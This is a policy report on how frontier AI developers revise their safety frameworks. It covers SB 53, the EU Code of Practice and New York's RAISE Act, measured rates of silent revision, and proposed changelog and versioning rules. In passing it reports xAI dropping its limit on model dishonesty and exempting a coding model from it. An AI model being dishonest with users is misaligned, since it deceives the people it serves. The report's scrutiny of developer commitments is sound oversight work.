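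Outsiders could change how they score companies, giving no credit for a safeguard a company has never promised, some credit for promising it, and full credit for carrying it out. A company that fell short of a promise would then still rank above one that had promised nothing. Outsiders would also have to record removed promises, or companies could improve their scores by deleting the ones they had broken.

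The worry applies less to silent revisions than to broken promises in general. A developer can make a precise commitment, remain free to change it, and avoid the charge of silence by listing the change. If scrutiny discourages a company from making promises it would not have kept, the public loses some reassurance but no protection.

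## What the law requires when a framework changes

California now requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and explain important changes to it. New York will do the same from January 2027. The European Union's code of practice has its own rules on revisions for companies that sign it. These rules mostly leave developers free to weaken their frameworks, but they affect what developers must disclose when they do.

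### California's thirty-day rule

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, puts its main duties on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Computing operations from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning also count, so a company can't stay under the limit by splitting training into stages.

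Such a developer must publish a framework on its website and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer defines its capability thresholds and what leads it to update the document. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and, within thirty days of making a "material modification", publish the modified framework "and a justification for that modification".

SB 53 requires a developer to publish the framework itself, not just a summary. The developer may redact parts of it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it generally has to describe what kind of information it removed and why. It must keep the redacted information for five years. The law doesn't require it to keep superseded versions online, so readers can compare the two versions only if someone saved the old one.

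The deadline also comes after the change, so a developer could release a model before publishing the change. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before it launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. SB 53 was not yet law, but its deadline would have let the company publish that change as late as 22 days after the launch.

### The EU Code and New York's RAISE Act

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the EU rules for models that pose "systemic risk", meaning the most advanced ones. Signing is voluntary and gives a company a simpler way to show that it complies with the AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rules on frameworks. Meta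 and Naver, which have both revised their frameworks, are not on the list.

A signatory must include a changelog with "any update", describing how and why the framework changed, along with a version number and a date. This is broader than California's duty because it does not depend on whether the change is material. The signatory must also assess its framework at least every twelve months, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate or is not being followed. The assessment must cover any failures to follow the framework since the previous assessment, and the reasons for them. The framework must be "at least state-of-the-art", which could rule out some changes that weaken it, though the signatory is the first to judge whether it meets that standard.

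Signatories must give the EU's AI Office the unredacted framework, and every update, within five business days of approving it internally. They only have to publish a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The summary can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would undermine their safeguards if published. A signatory could therefore give the AI Office a complete changelog and the public a much vaguer one. Zhu points out that the AI Office already has the documents it would need to calculate a silent revision rate for every signatory.

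The amended text of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats California's thirty-day rule almost word for word. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Unlike California's law, the Act lets a state office issue regulations, which may include further publication requirements, so New York could demand more detail about revisions without passing another law.

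| | SB 53 | EU Code | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In effect since 1 January 2026 | In use by signatories | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Regular review | At least once a year | At least every twelve months | At least once a year |
| Changes that need an account | Material modifications | Any update | Material modifications |
| Required account | Justification | Changelog saying how and why | Justification |
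| Deadline | Thirty days, to the public | Five business days, to the AI Office | Thirty days, to the public |
| What the public sees | The framework, with any redactions, and the justification | A summary, where necessary | The framework, with any redactions, and the justification |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | Depends on the AI Act, not the Code | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

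### Enforcement and federal pre-emption

Only California's Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53, so an outsider who finds an unexplained revision can publicize or report it but can't sue the developer over it. Gallagher argues the penalty is too small to deter anyone, noting that Anthropic's annual revenue was reportedly approaching $20 billion in early 2026. At that rate, the company took in $1 million about every 26 minutes. A fine could still embarrass a company that markets itself as safety-focused, and several violations could bring several fines.

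Employees may detect a violation more easily than outsiders because they can see drafts and internal rules. SB 53 protects staff who manage the risk of serious safety incidents if they report their employer to the Attorney General with reasonable cause to believe it has broken the law. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the RAISE Act has no such protection.

In September 2026, Zhu described California's duty in the same terms as the original law and reported no enforcement action over a revision. According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, the EU's AI Office could start enforcing the AI Act's rules for new general-purpose models in 2026 but must wait until 2027 for existing ones.

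Congress could end the state duties. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, meaning overrides it, and several federal proposals would do that:

- In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order against what it called "the most onerous and excessive" state AI laws. Its directives included possible lawsuits against states.
- In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws. Gallagher notes that it proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks in their place.
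- In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would pre-empt state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported.
- In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would override state laws but also let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

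The states' differing laws were still in place in early December. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expected the midterm elections to leave them in place for now but thought a federal standard could follow. If Congress pre-empts SB 53, the duty to justify revisions will disappear unless the federal law includes a similar duty.

### A reason without a list

Zhu distinguishes a justification, which explains why a developer changed its framework, from an enumeration, which lists what changed. A developer can provide either one without the other.

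Anthropic wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53, so the framework is a good test case. In its March 2026 changelog entry, Anthropic said it had revised its risk tiers "to better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments". It also introduced early tiers for harmful manipulation. The entry gives a reason and identifies the section that changed, but it doesn't describe how any existing tier changed, and Anthropic has withdrawn the earlier text that would show the changes.

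Zhu thinks an entry like this satisfies California's duty. Most companies will probably read the law the same way, but the Attorney General could argue otherwise. SB 53 requires a justification "for that modification", and readers can't judge whether a modification is justified without knowing what changed. The law also states that courts should interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes, which include transparency.

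The EU Code's wording is more demanding, because a changelog must describe how the framework changed as well as why. Zhu argues that a general line can satisfy this requirement too. But the Code calls for its measures to be read in light of their purpose, and a regulator would learn very little from "revised risk tiers" about how the tiers changed. The AI Office could reasonably ask for more, though it needs a detailed changelog less than the public does because it can compare the full texts.

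In its changelog, Microsoft cited regulatory obligations as the reason for changing its "update cadence". SB 53 and the EU Code require only a yearly review, and Microsoft's earlier practice was to discuss improvements every six months, so the revision lowered its commitment to the legal minimum. The stated reason was true, but it obscured this reduction, and a reader could easily have assumed that the law had forced Microsoft to do more.

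### When a modification is material

SB 53 does not define "material modification", as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) pointed out. Zhu's definition can't settle what the term means, because it applies to individual commitments. SB 53 refers to a modification of the whole framework, and a change could be material to one commitment without being material to the framework.

Suppose Microsoft had changed only the interval between its discussions. The change would be material under Zhu's definition, and the company would have to look for weaknesses in its framework only half as often. But its capability thresholds and required safeguards would be the same, and it would still meet the annual minimum. A company lawyer could reasonably conclude that the framework had not materially changed, in which case Microsoft would not owe the public a justification.

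The number of edited words is a poor guide to whether a change is material. Moving the comparison year in OpenAI's weapons threshold from 2021 to 2025 would change a single number, but it would be hard to argue that the change was immaterial, since identifying dangerous capabilities is a central purpose of the framework.

The developer first decides whether a change is material, and it may never have to explain a decision that a change isn't. By January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update three of the law's definitions, but these concern which models and companies the law covers. The department doesn't have to propose a definition of "material modification".

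### Two frameworks at the same company

Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a separate document to meet these legal requirements while keeping their older policies. This makes it harder to tell which revisions trigger the legal duties.

In its Frontier Compliance Framework, Anthropic promises to publish a changelog with justifications within thirty days of any material update. This goes slightly further than SB 53, which requires the justification but not the changelog. But Gallagher objects that the framework is much thinner than Anthropic's voluntary policy. An auditor could therefore find that Anthropic had fully complied with the framework without learning whether the company had kept the more demanding promises in its voluntary policy.

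The two documents can also change at different times. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research in version 3.1 of the Responsible Scaling Policy on 2 April 2026, but did not revise the corresponding tier in the compliance framework until 8 June, 67 days later. The documents therefore probably had different thresholds during that period, although nobody can confirm this without the withdrawn text. If the thirty-day period applies only to the compliance framework, it began when Anthropic changed that document, and the delay broke no deadline. Anthropic was faster the next time, updating the compliance framework 16 days after version 3.4 of its policy.

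OpenAI states that its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 is its framework under SB 53. The document is also the public summary of the company's framework under the EU Code. OpenAI promises to publish a changelog with "changes and justifications" within thirty days of a material update. If it keeps that promise in full, it will go further than California requires.

The new document covers harm on the scale of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, whereas the older Preparedness Framework covers thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The new document also includes harmful manipulation, which is close to the persuasion category that OpenAI dropped in 2025. But OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and defines no capability tiers for it, so it has not restored the old persuasion threshold.

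The most important difference is that the Frontier Governance Framework lacks the older policy's rule on halting development at the Critical level, although its highest cybersecurity tier has nearly the same definition as that level. The framework prohibits deployment if the remaining risk is too high. If the risk is acceptable, the model "may be approved for continued development".

SB 53 penalizes a developer that fails to comply with "its own frontier AI framework", which most simply read means the document the developer has designated. On that reading, even if OpenAI broke its rule on halting development when Astra reached Critical in August 2026, the Attorney General probably could not penalize it for doing so.

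SB 53 can arguably be read more broadly, because it defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks, which also describes the older policies. OpenAI writes that its two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices" and refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for how it governs deployment. When it published the new document, OpenAI also called the older one "the foundation" of its approach. These statements would help a regulator who wanted to enforce both documents, but a company could reply that it had kept a voluntary policy so that it could promise more than the law requires.

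SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them, so even a voluntary policy has some legal weight. A changelog that described a serious weakening as a clarification might break the law, unless the developer wrote it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. Leaving a change out of the changelog would be harder to challenge.

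The same uncertainty affects OpenAI's planned rewrite of the Preparedness Framework. If only the newer Frontier Governance Framework counts under the law, rewriting the Preparedness Framework would not by itself require a justification. But OpenAI has committed to keeping the Frontier Governance Framework up to date with its policies and procedures, and several tiers in that document repeat definitions from the Preparedness Framework. Changing those definitions would therefore probably require revising both documents.

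### xAI's revision of June 2026

xAI renamed its policy the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework on 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect. The new name closely matches the law's term, "frontier AI framework", which suggests that xAI expected the law to apply to it. Six months later it revised the document, making 44 material changes by Zhu's count and removing its limit on dishonesty.

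If xAI is a large frontier developer and this was a material modification, it had until 30 July 2026 to publish a justification. Zhu looked for a changelog, version history, post or other statement about the revision and found none. The collection runs to September, after that deadline.

This doesn't establish that xAI broke the law, and Zhu does not accuse it of doing so. Zhu was looking for accounts of what had changed, so the search could have missed a justification published on another page or in another form. The justification would still have to be easy to find, because SB 53 requires developers to publish it "clearly and conspicuously". To support an accusation, someone would need to search xAI's other publications or get an answer from the company.

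The EU Code requires a changelog and a version number for every update. xAI's published framework has neither, but the company may have included both in the full, non-public version for the AI Office.

### Disclosure before and after SB 53

Developers have not announced their changes more fully since SB 53 took effect. In the three revisions from before 2026 that Zhu could score, the strict silent revision rate was 60 percent (92 of 153 material changes). In the five since then, it was 67 percent (160 of 239). The lenient rate rose from 23 to 35 percent.

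These figures don't show that the law failed or made disclosure worse. Meta, Microsoft and Naver appear only in the later group, so the increase may reflect which companies happened to revise their frameworks. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both groups. Anthropic's strict rate rose from 56 to 67 percent, while DeepMind's fell from 75 to 48 percent. Their combined rate barely changed, from 61 to 63 percent.

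The later figure also leaves out some of the best accounts, because Zhu excluded redlined revisions from this comparison and four of Anthropic's five came after the law took effect. The earlier revisions were not all free of regulation either, since DeepMind published version 3.0 two months after the EU Code came out.

More revisions alone would not fix another problem with the comparison. Zhu measured changes to the developers' main frameworks, but SB 53 may apply to a different document. Anthropic's version 3.0 accounts for 86 of the 239 later changes, but the company had already designated its separate compliance framework to satisfy the law. Anthropic could have justified every change to that framework without affecting the rate.

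## Versioning and changelog rules that would expose a moved threshold

Neither SB 53 nor the EU Code gives the public a list of what changed in a framework, so outsiders have to find most changes by comparing texts. Developers could adopt, or regulators could require, publication rules that make this comparison quick and reveal some changes it would miss. Zhu and a few others have proposed some of these rules, and the rest are inferences from past revisions.

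### Knowing which text is in force

An outsider first needs to know which text was in force on a given date. The simplest rule is for a developer to give every changed file a new version number, even if the only change is a corrected typo. Signatories of the EU Code already have to number each update to their framework. Extending this requirement to every file on a public website is an inference, but following it would take little effort, since a small correction could take a number such as 1.1.1. Meta would have broken this rule when it narrowed the scope of its framework but kept the version number at 1.1.

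The rule should have no exception for trivial edits, because the developer would decide which edits were trivial. In July 2024, for example, the AI company Magic replaced the first version of its policy under the same label. The policy's trigger was a score of 50 percent on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. Zhu found that Magic had kept the trigger but replaced the baseline scores behind it with those of newer models, measured over a different period. Zhu judged the edit immaterial, but anyone asking whether 50 percent was a sensible trigger would want both sets of scores.

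Old versions also need permanent addresses. Anthropic gives each version of its Responsible Scaling Policy a separate file and links them all from one page. But in version 3.4, it promises to keep past Frontier Safety Roadmaps available and makes no such promise for past versions of the policy. Anthropic has withdrawn the old versions of its compliance framework, and it could do the same with the policy without breaking its promise to keep the current version on its website.

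If developers also published a hash for each file, anyone could prove that a saved copy was the file the developer had released. Zhu does this for every file in the collection, and adds a replacement file as a new entry instead of overwriting the old one. The suggestion that developers do the same is an inference from that practice. A developer could replace both a file and its hash on its own website, so depositing both with an independent archive would be safer.

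### Listing what changed

Zhu proposes an "enumeration duty" because a redline doesn't show which differences matter. A developer would have to list every material change and state whether it strengthened or weakened the commitment, so that readers could check each entry against the text.

Zhu adds that a redline satisfies this duty "mechanically", which is too generous, since a redline doesn't state the direction of a change. Zhu also warns that developers could comply in form only, by marking every edit without flagging the material ones. Requiring both a redline and a list of material changes would solve this, because readers could use the list to find the changes that matter and the redline to check that the list is complete.

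Each entry should also give a reason for the change. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* argues that without changelogs and reasons, outsiders can't easily distinguish a legitimate adaptation from a weakened commitment. It adds that this may matter most when the change comes close to an important release.

Anthropic wrote a good entry of this kind for version 3.4, with the old rule, the new rule and the direction of the change in one short paragraph. Anthropic previously had to share fully unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who have regular clearance, and now has to share them with at least 200 employees. It explained that some information is too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company, and said that other staff would still receive reports with minimal redactions.

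A complete list can be kept to a reasonable length. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy has 86 material changes, and a list with 100 words on each would be 8,600 words long, much shorter than the account Anthropic published.

Matching old commitments to new ones would be much faster if each commitment had a number that it kept when the developer reworded or moved it. The developer would never reuse a number, and would mark a dropped commitment as removed, as legislatures do with a repealed section of a statute. This rule is an inference, although Zhu assigns similar identifiers to track the coding. The rule would have left a visible gap when Anthropic dropped its list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

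The numbering should also cover companion documents, with one history for all of them. This is another inference. A developer that keeps several logs can leave a change out of one, as Anthropic did in March 2025 when it recorded a dropped promise in its policy's changelog but not on its website. In April 2026, Anthropic promised to log all further changes in both places, but keeping a single log would be simpler.

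The history should also record when a measure stops being a commitment. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's old policy presented some measures as unilateral commitments, while version 3.0 only recommends them to the whole industry. The wording of such a measure could stay almost the same, so a reader who compared only the text might not notice that the company no longer promised it.

### A change record for DeepMind's "2x" threshold

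The record below applies these rules together to Google DeepMind's 2025 change to its threshold for AI research, as reconstructed from the published texts. The commitment number is invented, and "Google to state" marks information that only the company has.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Commitment | ML-1, first threshold for models that accelerate AI research |
| Old text | Version 2.0, 4 February 2025, page 5; hash of the last corrected file begins 14a48e4 |
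| New text | Version 3.0, 22 September 2025, page 13; hash begins 87ebf40 |
| Edit 1: use of the model | "Can or has been used" becomes "Has been used". **Weaker**, because a model that could accelerate research no longer meets the threshold until someone has used it that way |
| Edit 2: amount of acceleration | "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" becomes "substantially accelerating". **Unclear**, because the new text gives no example of how much is substantial |
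| Edit 3: baseline | "2020-2024 rates" becomes "historical rates". **Unclear**, because the effect depends on which years count |
| Overall direction | Weaker |
| Reason for each edit | Google to state |
| Changed tests or pass marks | Google to state |
| Related text in companion documents | Google to state |
| Date of notice and date of effect | Google to state |
| Results | For each model assessed in the following year, Google to state whether it meets the old wording and whether it meets the new wording |

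With this record, a reader could see the effect of each edit in a minute. Google might have had good reasons for all three edits, and it could have explained them there.

Anthropic already keeps similar records for its Frontier Safety Roadmap. When it completes or meaningfully changes a goal, it moves the old version to an archive page. For the red-teaming goal it met in October 2026, the page lists the original wording and its date, the target date, and the dates the company completed and removed the goal. A record like this would be even more useful for a goal the company had weakened.

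### Tests, pass marks and old thresholds

A developer could expose changes in testing by keeping a dated log of every test that counts toward a threshold, its pass mark, and any change to either. This rule is an inference. Anthropic's experience suggests that a log would work better than a fixed list. In 2024 the company stopped specifying its tests in advance because they might miss new risks. Its most accurate tests also changed too often for the board to approve each one. With a log, a developer could still change a test at any time, as long as it recorded the change.

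Anthropic could add a log of threshold changes to its Risk Reports with little effort, because version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy already requires each report to review notable changes to the company's safeguards and any missed safety goals. If publishing a pass mark would make a test easier to game, Anthropic could report only whether the mark had gone up or down.

When a developer changes a threshold, it should also report its results against both the old and new wording for perhaps a year. This rule is an inference, and no developer appears to follow it. Zhu similarly suggests that researchers who score frameworks state which version they scored and score the framework again after a revision.

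Anthropic's threshold for AI research shows why companies should report against both the old and new versions of a threshold. Zinner notes that Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, then announced in November 2026 that it had. The July revision had made the April threshold harder to meet, so Anthropic must have met the April version too, possibly months earlier. If it had reported against both, outsiders would know whether the revision delayed the announcement.

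Companies and reviewers have published revised assessments before. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic changed its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February 2026 from "very low" to "low". It had not originally considered the platforms it uses to collect human feedback. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that METR reviewed part of the same February report twice, once as the report stood on 27 April and once taking account of changes it expected Anthropic to make. An appendix explained the main differences. Neither example involved a moved threshold, but both show that it is practical to publish a new assessment without hiding the old one.

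### Notice before a change takes effect

Outsiders can influence a revision only if they see it in time. In May 2025, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed a public comment period, thinking even a short one could help. He was writing in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* (Greenblatt, 2024), a forum thread where Greenblatt had criticized Anthropic's weaker security standard.

He had first partly defended late changes, arguing that a company may understand a risk better as the decision approaches and may then reasonably conclude that a lower standard is enough. Greenblatt replied that much of a safety policy's value comes from letting people comment on it in advance and press for a better one. He accepted that a reasonable company might sometimes weaken a policy just as it was applying it, but thought others should regard this as somewhat bad by default, especially if the company didn't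 explain it well.

Anthropic has weakened its promise to give notice of policy changes. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes version 2.0 of the policy, in which Anthropic promised to update the public text "before any changes take effect". In version 3.4, it promises to publish a new version "prior to or on its effective date", which allows it to give no advance notice at all. The practical difference is small, because a few minutes' notice would have satisfied the old wording, but no entry in the policy's changelog mentions the change.

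OpenAI gave a different kind of notice in August 2026, when it announced that it would rewrite its framework. Constantin reported that outside organizations would be involved. People therefore knew a revision was coming, but not what it would contain.

xAI published its framework as a draft in February 2025 and the final version six months later, which left plenty of time for comment. But xAI still dropped its promise of external testing without explanation. A developer that consults the public should therefore also have to list what it changed between the draft and the final text.

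A waiting period could be harmful if it delayed better safeguards. One solution (an inference) is to let changes that strengthen a policy take effect immediately and make changes that weaken it wait 30 days. Under this rule, the security standard that Anthropic weakened on 14 May 2025 would have stayed in force until 13 June, three weeks after the company launched Claude Opus 4. Anthropic would have had to meet the old standard, delay the launch or openly declare an exception.

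### Lessons from medicine and securities law

Medical researchers have faced a similar problem. Before a clinical trial, they are supposed to state which outcomes they will measure, such as deaths or heart attacks. If they choose different outcomes after seeing the data, an ineffective treatment can look successful. ClinicalTrials.gov, a registry run by the US government, gives each trial a permanent number and keeps a public history of changes to its entry.

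Public registration made these switches detectable but did not end them. *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Mathieu et al., 2009) examined 147 properly registered trials and found that the published outcomes differed from the registered ones in 31 percent of them. In 19 of the 23 trials where the effect of the difference could be assessed, it favored statistically significant results.

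In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale, Dale and colleagues (2019) described trying to correct such reports soon after publication. They checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals and wrote letters about the 58 they thought needed correction. The journals published only 23 of the letters, with a median delay of 99 days, and individual journals accepted anywhere from none to all of them. A public history of safety frameworks would probably have similar limits. Someone would have to compare the versions regularly, and outsiders would still need a way to get errors corrected.

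US securities law requires public companies to report certain important events on Form 8-K. Under Item 5.05, a company generally has four business days to disclose a substantive amendment to the code of ethics that covers its top executives. Technical and administrative edits don't have to be disclosed. The company must also disclose any waiver that exempts one of those executives from the code. This includes an "implicit waiver", in which the company learns of a material departure from the code and fails to act within a reasonable time.

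Safety frameworks need a rule similar to the securities rule, because a developer can exempt a model without changing the framework's text. One option, inferred from the securities rule, is for the developer to keep a log of exceptions. xAI would then have had to record its decision that its limit on dishonesty did not apply to a coding model.

Experience with the securities rule suggests that such a log might stay nearly empty. *Placebo Ethics* (Rodrigues and Stegemoller, 2010) found that companies rarely disclosed waivers, even when they had dealings with their own executives that seemed to require one. A company can avoid disclosure by writing a loose code or by deciding that its conduct does not depart from the code. AI developers could do the same with their frameworks.

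### What the rules would have exposed

Applied to five past cases, the rules would have exposed four:

| Past case | Rules that would have exposed it | What readers would have learned |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's threshold for AI research, 2025 | Redline, list of changes, double reporting | That the threshold no longer covered a model merely able to accelerate research |
| Meta's narrower scope under the same version label, 2025 | New version number, published hashes, redline | That a new file existed and left out models that only match the best available |
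| OpenAI's footnote on fine-tuned and other derived models, 2025 | Redline, list of changes | That these models would ordinarily need no additional safety measures |
| Anthropic's commitment on security audits, 2026 | Permanent numbers, one history for all documents, permanent addresses | Whether and when the commitment moved, and how much detail it lost |
| OpenAI's reading of its safeguards against misalignment for GPT-5.3-Codex, 2026 | None | Nothing, because OpenAI changed no text and did not think it was making an exception |

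The last case is hard to solve with publication rules. OpenAI believed it was following its framework, so it would have had nothing to enter in a log of exceptions. The same is true of its 2025 decision that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Outsiders can discover an interpretation like this only when the developer applies it to a model, and only if they know enough about the model to see that something is missing.

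### Objections

Developers would label their own changes, perhaps too leniently. But every entry would contain the old and new wording, so readers could dispute a label without searching for the text. Developers would also need to judge only whether a change was material and in which direction it moved, the two questions on which the coders in Zhu's study agreed closely.

A developer could still leave a change off the list by deciding it was not material. The redline would show the omission, and the developer should then correct the list openly. Zhu's own policy on errors, which requires a dated note of each correction with the affected entry and the reason, would work well here.

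Developers can't publish every security detail, but they can often describe a change without revealing how their defenses work. When Anthropic weakened its security standard in May 2025, it said which employees it was excluding without disclosing anything about its security controls. For more sensitive cases, Anthropic's redaction rules for Risk Reports are a useful model. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must disclose that it has removed something and aim to give a brief reason. An outside reviewer who sees the full report can comment publicly on whether the redactions are reasonable.

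A change record could work in the same way. The developer would state that it had weakened a security commitment, withhold the wording, and name a reviewer who had read both versions. This is an inference, and such a record would require more outside review than Anthropic now guarantees. Its policy requires outside review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests it, or if a report is significantly redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for AI research. Anthropic based its November announcement on models it expects to build, so it is unclear whether any current model has crossed that threshold.

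The hardest objection to answer is that these rules could discourage specific commitments. Vague commitments rarely need revising, so a developer that made only vague ones would have few changes to record. The rules could partly prevent this by counting it as a weakening when a developer replaces a precise commitment with a vague one. That would protect existing commitments but might make developers more reluctant to add new ones. Requiring only redlines and lists at first would keep the burden low, because it would postpone the waiting period, the rule most likely to put developers off.

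### Who could check the list, and at what cost

Zhu's study has 710 entries, or about 59 per revision. If a reader spent five minutes on each entry, which is only an assumption, checking an average revision would take about five hours, and checking version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which has 95 entries, would take about eight. Careful work would take longer, since Zhu had to re-examine about a third of the entries. Even so, developers issued only ten revisions in the first nine months of 2026, so one person could check them all part-time.

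If the developer listed its changes, checking would be faster, because the reader would only have to confirm that each passage marked in the redline was either on the list or harmless.

Volunteers now do much of this work. Greenblatt wrote that criticizing Anthropic was "quite time consuming and costly" for him. He said he had other concerns about AI companies that he had not discussed publicly, and suspected that other people did too.

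Paid reviewers could do the work more reliably. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it has followed the main procedural commitments in its policy. Recording changes is one of its procedural commitments, so the reviewer could check the changelog with little extra work. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that G42 had also committed to annual external audits of its compliance. OpenAI had committed to third-party checks of its security controls, but not to an audit of whether it followed its framework.

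A reviewer paid by the developer may hesitate to criticize it. Anthropic excludes organizations with a financial interest in the company from reviewing its Risk Reports. It also says reviewers should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for revenue. The same conditions would suit whoever checks a changelog. The EU's AI Office would be more independent, but someone else would have to check revisions by companies that haven't signed the EU Code, such as Meta and Naver.
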